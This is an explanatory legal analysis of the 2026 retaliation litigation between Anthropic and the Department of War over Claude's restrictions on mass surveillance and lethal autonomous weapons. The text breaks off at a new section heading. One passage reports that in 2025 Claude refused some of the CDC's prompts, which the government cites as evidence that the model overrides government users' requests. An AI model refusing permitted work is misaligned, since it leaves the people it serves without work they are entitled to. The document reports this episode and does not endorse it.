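# Are an AI developer's published behavioural policies protected against government retaliation?

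## The policies, the dispute with the Pentagon and the legal test for retaliation

Developers of large AI models publish policies on how their models should behave and what customers may not do with them. It is unsettled whether the United States Constitution protects a developer that the government penalises for keeping to such a policy, especially for refusing a military or surveillance use. As of late November 2026, the First Amendment protected a developer that argued for its policy in public, but did not require the government to buy from a developer that would not give the policy up. When a developer has both refused a contract term and defended the refusal in the press, the courts that have ruled so far disagree about whether the government punished the refusal or the public defence of it.

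Both rulings come from one dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name since a September 2025 executive order) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude and declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had punished the company for criticising them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that this did not violate the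 First Amendment.

### What the documents are

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave and why. The developer also uses it to train the model. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, describing it as a set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against the avoidance of harm, and respecting privacy and political freedom. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. One of its central rules ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from a business building on the model, then instructions from the user.

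A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model, and it binds them as a term of their contract. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit weapons development. Anthropic wrote a version for the Department of War with fewer prohibitions than ordinary customers accept, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute. The D.C. Circuit's example of autonomous warfare is a system in which Claude identifies an object as a military target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the weapon, all without human involvement.

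Anthropic can waive a clause of a usage policy with a signature, but to undo the effect of its constitution on a model, it has to train another model.

Judge Lin described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. The outermost is the usage policy. The second is a set of real-time safeguards, software that watches for activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes steps in. The third is the training itself, which is meant to make the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers with weaker protections, rather than the commercial version. The safeguard on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Department's work allowed foreign intelligence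 analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Lin found that only "a purely contractual limit" remained. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and could not directly see how the Department used the model. Once a copy of Claude is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, switch it off or read the prompts. Anthropic can update the model only by supplying a complete replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before approving it for operations. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose and Anthropic had found out, the company would have had whatever remedy the contract provided.

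That finding concerns only the usage policy, not the training, and the majority in the D.C. Circuit looked mainly at the training. It noted Anthropic's admission that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and added that such restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The government's lawyers in California pointed repeatedly to an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency was using the commercial model at the time, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no evidence that anyone there suspected malice or even carelessness. Still, the developer's training choices did override a government user's request, and waiving a contract clause would not have prevented that.

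### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklisting

The relationship went well for about a year and a half. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified government data. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two restrictions were in force throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department had not regarded them as a security risk, and that outside the talks over usage terms, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers.

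The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil. Officials told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. They exchanged draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he added that, in Anthropic's view, the law had not been written with AI's capabilities in mind. He told Michael on 15 January that the proposals came from knowing how the models fail and were not an attempt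 to second-guess the military. He also offered several times to help the Department switch suppliers. Anthropic gave a non-technical reason too, saying that giving up the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values".

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy. In a section of his AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. This is one of the government's stronger facts, because a rule that applies to every supplier is hard to describe as a reprisal against one of them.

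By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he gave The New York Times an interview on the same subject. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Judge Lin adopted the account of the meeting given by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government has not disputed. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being insecure or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. He threatened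 either to designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute on supplies essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and that some were beyond what the technology could do safely. He said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

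President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights. He called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs" who had tried to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and make it obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

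Hegseth followed on X a little over an hour later, writing that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk and announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, the ban covered even business unrelated to a contractor's military work. Anthropic was to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

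Lawyers on either side can cite these posts. "Virtue-signaling" and "ideology" are complaints about what a company says and believes, while "Terms of Service" and "veto power" are complaints about a contract. "Strong-arm" could be either, but Judge Lin took it to mean public pressure because the private negotiations had been courteous throughout.

Agencies with no connection to warfare complied within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down an internal request to use Claude.

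The written justification came afterwards. On 2 March Michael signed a four-page memorandum, and in the California case it was the government's entire rationale. Part of it is about technology. AI models are easy to manipulate, Michael wrote, and Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, so that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The part that matters most for the First Amendment is a paragraph on how a business negotiation had become a national security threat. Michael described the risk as rising in steps:

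- Anthropic insisted on "terms of service that would constrain the DoW" more tightly than the law does.
- It asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the negotiations for its "own public relations" and began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- During active military operations, its leaders "questioned the use of their technology".

Two of these items are less serious than they first appear. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, at which Anthropic's side said that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other place in the chain of command. A military might reasonably refuse to call a supplier for an exception, but this requirement is much less than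 the memorandum implies. The "questioning" was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department before the posts of 27 February that the company had no objection to that use. The D.C. Circuit majority gave this episode more weight, saying that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation overseas had left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

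The item about the press is the most useful part of the memorandum for Anthropic's case. The rest describes a supplier whose terms and conduct had become unacceptable, but in this item an official states, in the document that justifies the penalty, that the company became more dangerous by talking to reporters. The memorandum also helped the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny, the majority took the Department's reasons largely from the memorandum.

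On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. This finding allows the government to exclude a supplier from certain systems because someone might sabotage or subvert them. The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the military's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, lets an agency bar a supplier from its information technology contracts and subcontracts. Both designations were narrower than Hegseth's post, since neither forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a public database of civil rights litigation, records that as of September 2026 no other American company had ever received the designation.

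Anthropic got its letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The same day, the news site The Information published an internal memorandum in which Amodei had told his staff that the safety terms of OpenAI's new deal with the Pentagon were "safety theater". The government's lawyers later cited the leak as a reason for distrust, but the memorandum was published a day after Hegseth made his decision. On 5 March the Department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products off all Department systems within 180 days.

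### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and courts apply it to retaliation as well as to outright bans. It binds only the government, so a bank that drops Claude because its directors dislike Anthropic's usage policy violates no constitutional right, and neither does a private customer that leaves because it cannot get different terms.

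The position changes when officials tell private firms whom to deal with. Hegseth's post was a government act even though contractors would have carried out its instructions, and much of the damage Anthropic described would have come through them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of associating with it. The company estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the Department, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

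To win a retaliation claim in the federal courts of the western states, a plaintiff has to prove three things. Judge Lin took them from a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, in a case brought by an Arizona students' association:

1. The plaintiff did something that the Constitution protects, such as speaking on a matter of public concern.
2. The government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to do it.
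3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the government's response.

The government did not contest the second part, and would have struggled to. On the first, it argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation is protected speech. Lin found that Anthropic's statements about the two restrictions and its reasons for them were protected, whether made in public or to Hegseth in person. That ruling covers statements about a policy, and leaves open whether the policy itself, the constitution or the list of forbidden uses, is also speech.

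Most of the disagreement is over the third part of the test and the same-decision defence that follows it. Once a plaintiff has proved all three parts, the government can still win if it proves that it *would* have done the same thing without the protected speech. Showing that it lawfully *could* have done so is not enough.

Suppose two developers refuse the "all lawful uses" term, one silently and the other with a public explanation in The New York Times. If the Department would have blacklisted both, the defence succeeds and the outspoken company loses, even if officials were rude about its interview. The defence fails if the Department would only have let the silent company's contract lapse. The government told Lin that silence would have made no difference, because the refusal alone created the risk. Lin did not believe this, but the D.C. Circuit majority, ruling on the § 4713 designation,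 found that the refusal was the reason. The silent company is hypothetical, so each court had to infer how the Department would have treated it from the posts, the memorandum and the order of events.

### Where the two cases stand

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to § 4713 exclusions. It made no such rule for § 3252, so the company challenged that designation, together with the two directives of 27 February, in a district court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

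The early rulings favoured different sides. Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. The Department reconsidered and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company then filed a second petition as a precaution, which is why the D.C. Circuit case has two numbers.

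Both final rulings can stand, at least for now. They concern parallel designations under different laws, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) noted. Lin's judgment lifts the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the § 3252 designation, but leaves the Department free to choose another supplier. The § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

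Both sides are challenging the rulings they lost. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold on 27 April until the Washington case is over. The government will then have 21 days to tell that court how it wants to proceed. Clearinghouse listed the appeal as still open in October. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the panel's decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court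 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a thin basis for a forecast. The dates in the right-hand column below follow the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | The California case | The D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, plus the two directives of 27 February 2026 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin (No. 26-cv-01996) | D.C. Circuit, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162) |
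| Dates in 2026 | Filing 9 March; preliminary injunction 26 March; final ruling 27 August | Filing 9 March; denial of a stay 8 April; argument 19 May; ruling 25 September |
| Result | Anthropic won on the First Amendment, due process and most statutory claims | The Department won 2–1 on all claims; Judge Henderson dissented |
| Present status | Lin refused to pause her ruling; Ninth Circuit appeal No. 26-2011, from the March injunction, on hold and still open in October | Petition for rehearing by the full court, filed 13 October, pending on 20 November |

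## The view that the government punished protected speech

Anthropic agrees that the Department of War may stop buying Claude, but it alleges that officials set out to cripple the company because it publicly explained why it would not change its terms. Judge Lin accepted that claim provisionally in March 2026 and in a final ruling in August. Her two rulings contain the strongest arguments for it.

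### The March injunction

To win a preliminary injunction, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win its case and that waiting for a final ruling would do it irreparable harm. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin noted that nobody disputed that the Department could drop Claude and look for a supplier willing to accept the "all lawful uses" term. She then asked why the government had gone much further. The President's directive barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and Hegseth's barred any company with a Claude-powered customer service chatbot from being a defence contractor. If the worry was control over military operations, Lin wrote, the Department "could just stop using Claude". She called punishing the company for inviting public scrutiny "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

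The breadth of the measures is good evidence that officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, but weaker evidence of why they wanted to. An official enraged by a refused contract term could overreact as badly as one enraged by an interview, so Lin also needed evidence that the punishment was a response to what Anthropic had said.

Michael called the March ruling "a disgrace" and alleged "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Yet by the final stage of the case, the government's lawyers were not disputing Anthropic's account of the 24 February meeting, or its evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it. This helped Anthropic a good deal, because a court can grant summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial, only if there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. That standard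 is hard to meet when the question is one of motive. Lin had to conclude that no reasonable factfinder could side with the government, but two appellate judges sided with it a month later when they reviewed the parallel designation on largely the same documents.

### What counted as protected speech

Lin counted as protected speech Amodei's long-standing public advocacy on AI safety, his public argument with the Department over which restrictions Claude needed and who should set them, and what he told Hegseth in person. All of it concerned a matter of public importance, and the Supreme Court gives speech on such matters the most protection.

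The government argued that the case involved no speech because everything Anthropic said was connected to a contract negotiation. It also argued that objections to the terms of a single contract did not become a matter of public concern merely because Anthropic aired them. Lin answered with two Supreme Court decisions.

In *Janus* (2018), an Illinois state employee objected to paying fees to a union he had not joined. The Court held that the fees violated the First Amendment, partly because a public-sector union's speech in bargaining with a state affects public spending and is therefore of great public concern. If bargaining over employee benefits is of great public concern, an argument about whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans easily is too. Lin added that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, not just the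 wording of one contract.

In *Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its gun advocacy. The regulator argued that she had acted against business practices, not expression. The Court rejected that argument, and Lin relied on the rejection to conclude that officials cannot take a case outside the First Amendment by targeting a critic's business relationships.

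These decisions defeat the government's blanket argument, but neither establishes a right to refuse a contract term. *Janus* concerned whether a non-member had to pay for a union's bargaining, and in *Vullo* the state was not buying anything from the Association. *Vullo* is arguably a better precedent against Hegseth's order to contractors than for the point Lin cited it for, because *Vullo* also involved an official using power over third parties to isolate a critic.

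Lin also widened the category of protected speech between March and August. In March she relied on Anthropic's public statements and expressly left open whether private contract talks could be protected on their own. In August her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that Anthropic engaged in protected speech when it told the Department, "privately and publicly", about the two restrictions and "the practical and moral reasons" for them. On the August reasoning, a developer's email to an under secretary explaining why a model should not select targets has the same protection as a newspaper interview. Lin did not say that Anthropic's refusal, as distinct from the reasons it gave, was speech.

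At oral argument, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no, and did not want to rule out arguing in a future case that it would not. Lin wrote that existing law had already ruled out that argument.

### The evidence of chill and of motive

The government conceded that the sanctions would discourage an ordinary speaker. The test is objective, so it did not matter that Amodei himself kept talking. Despite the concession, Lin cited thirty-eight people working on AI, who told her that the sanctions were chilling professional debate about the risks of advanced systems. She also quoted a June brief from Industry Trade Associations (2026), whose members hold government contracts and feared being sanctioned in the same way, without any findings or process. In March, a group of investors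 who choose companies partly for their values had warned that firms would stop saying things these investors need to hear.

Lin found that the punishment followed soon after the speech and that the officials had expressed hostility to the speech. The Ninth Circuit treats both facts as classic evidence of a retaliatory motive.

The government's hostility is easy to show. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and in his memorandum, Michael gave the company's decision to "publicly spat with DoW" as a reason to distrust it. Lin also relied on the order of events. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before the Department had begun the formal designation process, which made little sense to her "except as an attempt to swiftly make a public example" of a critic. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors'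 dealings with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why the Secretary had issued it, he said, "I don't know." The ban could still frighten contractors, and by the time of the hearing law firms were already telling clients to audit their exposure to Anthropic.

The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appears. The sanctions came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February, but that was also the day Hegseth's ultimatum expired, and Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before the statement. Lin answered that the dispute had been in the press since January, and that nothing in the record shows anyone raising a supply chain risk before then. This answers the objection that the threat came before the statement, but it does not fully separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the deadlock, because the talks were also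 stalling in those weeks.

The memorandum is better evidence. Lin read it to mean that Anthropic became a supply chain risk "principally" because of its public relations and its hostility in the press. That overstates the memorandum somewhat, since Michael listed the terms of service first. But Anthropic only had to prove that its speech was a substantial motivating factor, not the main one, and Michael comes close to admitting that it was in his item about the press.

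### Why the same-decision defence failed

Once Anthropic had proved this much, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same sanctions without the speech. In March its lawyers argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to the Department's term, but Lin told them this was the wrong question.

She argues that the defence could fail even if the government is right that signing would have prevented the sanctions. Suppose officials blacklisted Anthropic because it had both refused the term and embarrassed them in public, and would not have done so for either reason alone. Anthropic could then have avoided the sanctions by either signing or staying silent. The test is whether officials would have imposed the sanctions if Anthropic had refused the term but stayed silent, and in this case they would not have.

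By the summer the government had corrected its argument. Its lawyers said that if Anthropic had refused the term "without making any public statements", the Department "still would have assessed the same risk". This addresses the right question, although the Department could have assessed the same risk without imposing the same punishment. Lin rejected the claim on the evidence.

Part of that evidence was that the Department had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude during two years under the same restrictions. As late as August 2025, the General Services Administration agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government. If the restrictions were a sign that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, the officials who did the security vetting would probably have noticed before clearing the company.

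The government can fairly reply that the Department's demand had changed, even though the restrictions had not. A supplier that keeps a term after the Secretary has ordered every AI contract to exclude it reveals more about itself than one that keeps a term nobody has asked it to drop. The two good years before the order therefore cannot show how the Department would have treated a supplier that kept the term afterwards.

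It matters more whether anyone in the Department distrusted Anthropic after it began refusing and before the dispute became public. Anthropic was already defending the restrictions in private in early December. The government offered one document from the negotiations, an email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust. Lin found that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the Department, not questioning whether the Department could trust Anthropic. Nearly all the other records supporting the designation date from 2 March or later. The exception is an outside vendor's due diligence report of 26 February, two days after Hegseth's threat, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Department later described.

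The best reason to think Lin was right is that the government could not produce a single expression of concern from the short period when Anthropic was refusing quietly. The government had the burden of proof, and it needed some evidence of how officials reacted to a quiet refusal.

Michael's "very close" email of 4 March showed that the two sides were still negotiating. The government argued that a Department bent on punishing speech would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. Lin instead saw a courteous negotiation by email alongside a public campaign of punishment. Since officials were still willing to discuss the contract, she inferred that it was the publicity that had angered them. She found it plausible that they would have made a quiet deal once they had finished making an example of the company.

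The email seriously undermines the security rationale. On 2 March Michael had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat, yet two days later he was trying to sign a contract with it. Later events weaken the rationale further. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin did not believe that a government would do this with a company it really suspected of planning to poison its software. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

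But evidence that officials did not fear sabotage does not prove that they were punishing speech. They might have used the designation to force Anthropic to accept the term. That would explain both the ultimatum and the continuing talks, and officials might then have made the same threat to a company that had stayed silent. The posts fit this explanation badly because they gave Anthropic little reason to make a late concession. Trump wrote that the government would not do business with the company again, and Hegseth wrote that his decision was final.

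The first point in Lin's order is less convincing. The government had told her that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by signing on 27 February. But three days earlier, Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid them by signing. The passage is more useful as evidence that the government's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had filed evidence that it cannot do so, he wrote only about the risk from updates.

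If the Ninth Circuit reviews this reasoning, it will have to consider its own decision from earlier in 2026 in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. There it upheld the same-decision defence for an executive order, even though talking points released with the order contained hostile remarks. Lin distinguished the case because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and the hostile remarks were outside it, whereas Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the directives themselves. This distinction fits the directives well, but it is a little harder to apply to the formal designation, which follows the wording of the statute. The complaints about the press appear only in the attached memorandum.

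Lin also held that *Pickering* balancing, a test for speech by government contractors that is more lenient toward the government, did not apply and would not have changed the outcome if it had.

### What Lin did not decide

Lin did not need Anthropic's other First Amendment theories because she had found ordinary retaliation, and she said in a footnote that she was not deciding them. One was content and viewpoint discrimination, the claim that the government had burdened speech because of its subject or the opinion it expressed. Another was retaliation under the Petition Clause, which protects the right to ask the government to change course.

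The judge also did not decide whether a usage policy is itself speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic, acknowledged in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that the court had left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology "are protected speech in their own right".

Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses a term and gives its reasons can sue if officials punish it for stating them. A company that withholds its reasons out of caution could have a weaker First Amendment claim if officials punish it for refusing, because it would have to persuade a court that the refusal or the policy behind it is expression.

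### What Anthropic's supporters added

EFF joined the free-speech group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations in a brief telling Lin that she did not have to guess at officials' motives, because the officials had announced them. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) places the dispute in a pattern of open reprisals that includes the administration's measures against law firms, Harvard University and the makers of an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. The pattern makes a retaliatory motive more believable. But the groups also wrote that Hegseth's criticisms "were all based on Anthropic's Usage Policy for Claude". The government could agree with that, and it helps Anthropic only if the policy is itself expression, as the groups argued. Lin avoided this difficulty by tying the punishment to Anthropic's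 public statements instead.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) explained why a contract clause could be a matter of public concern. In a brief for the D.C. Circuit case, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance because the executive often decides in secret what is lawful. Their main example is StellarWind, the warrantless wiretapping programme that the National Security Agency started soon after September 11th. Government lawyers approved it in secret memoranda, which the public saw only years later. The two groups added that agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers without the warrant or court order they would otherwise need.

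If the ACLU and CDT are right, an argument over the words "all lawful uses" is an argument about surveillance policy, and the government was wrong to tell Lin that Anthropic had merely aired a contract grievance. They also mentioned that, according to press reports, Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' communications with people abroad. This affects how much the surveillance restriction would achieve, but the First Amendment still protects a speaker whose choice of limits is debatable.

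The brief from AI workers is notable mainly because its signatories included employees of Anthropic's competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the company, and that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. The signatories argued that the sanctions would silence the people best placed to warn of catastrophic misuse. Their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, which makes their fear more credible. Irpan (2026), in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, stressed that everyone had signed in a personal capacity, so the brief is evidence of what researchers feared, not of OpenAI's or Google's position. Microsoft filed a brief as a company, supporting a temporary halt to the designation.

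TechNet and three other technology trade associations made a mainly commercial argument in an April brief in the D.C. Circuit case (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). They pointed out that for over thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, and that companies traditionally sell those products on their ordinary commercial terms. If an agency can respond to an unwelcome term by declaring the seller a security risk, they wrote, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth having. This argument would hold even if Anthropic had never spoken to the press, so it supports the company's procurement claims more than its speech claim. The associations also said briefly that the Department appeared to have punished Anthropic for its perceived viewpoint and tried to make it alter an expressive product.

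### The relief, and what the Department may still do

Lin's First Amendment judgment covers every agency in the case except a few, because Anthropic conceded it had no evidence that those agencies had taken part. They include the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board and the National Endowment for the Arts, which Lin had used as an example in March. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the measures were unlawful, to have the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's directive set aside, and to a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order.

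The government objected that Anthropic did not need both an injunction and an order setting aside the Department's actions. Lin replied that setting those actions aside would not cover the President's directive, which other agencies could start carrying out again, and would not prevent new retaliation. The President was not a defendant, so the injunction binds the agencies that would act on his instructions.

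The government also argued that Anthropic had suffered no lasting harm, because it was still speaking freely, its valuation had risen and it had not lost its federal contracts. Lin attributed all of this to her March injunction, which had kept the sanctions from taking effect. She then refused to delay the permanent injunction by even seven days, because the government had complied with the earlier one for more than five months without identifying any harm from it.

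The ruling does not oblige the Department to use Claude. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it permanently blocked the designation but left the Department free to choose another AI vendor "through lawful means". That condition does limit the Department, because on Lin's reasoning it could not end a contract solely to stop a supplier from criticising the President. But Lin, Anthropic and the government all agree that the Department may let Anthropic's contract lapse if the company will not accept the "all lawful uses" term.

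## The view that the government was answering a refused contract term

The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim on causation alone. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" the company's advocacy on the safe use of AI, and that shutting Claude out of the Department's supply chain was a materially adverse action. But in a passage reproduced by Reason magazine, Katsas wrote that the court could "discern no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. He said the Department removed Anthropic because the company would not agree to a term that officials considered essential to national security. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the statute and did not reach the First Amendment, so no judge on the panel voted for Anthropic's speech claim.

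### The argument from the timeline

Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. By its own account, Anthropic had campaigned for restrictions on AI since its founding, and it called model safety "the core of Anthropic's mission". In 2024 and 2025 the Department took no action against the company for this. It awarded Anthropic the agreement worth up to $200 million and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for limits on AI-powered weapons in democracies, and the Department went on negotiating. It acted only when the talks broke down. Hegseth made his demand on 24 February and Amodei refused on the 26th. Hegseth announced the exclusion on the 27th and signed the formal determination on 3 March.

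This is a good argument because it compares Anthropic with itself at different times. The company held the same opinions throughout, but its refusal became final just before the penalty.

Some of the private evidence in the California case also fits the argument. According to the account Judge Lin adopted, Hegseth also said at the 24 February meeting that the Department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. That is a complaint about contract terms, and he made it in private. Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in the press with some concern in their emails, but they kept exchanging drafts. If the publicity had been the real offence, Michael would probably have been angrier about it in private.

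The argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on which speech the court has in mind. Katsas, summarising the holding at the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, described the speech as Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had found retaliation for more specific speech, Anthropic's public argument with the Department in January and February over the Department's own demand. Officials can tolerate years of general advocacy from a supplier and still retaliate when the supplier embarrasses them during a negotiation. The two quiet years provide little evidence about that possibility. The January essay provides slightly more, but Amodei was writing about what democracies in general should do with AI.

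In his statement of 26 February, which Katsas called a "final, public refusal", Amodei refused the term and also made a public argument about surveillance and weapons. The penalty came a day later, so the timing cannot show whether the refusal or the argument provoked it. If Amodei had turned the term down in a one-line email and published nothing, the timing would be much better evidence that the refusal provoked the penalty.

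### Hegseth's post as a complaint about access

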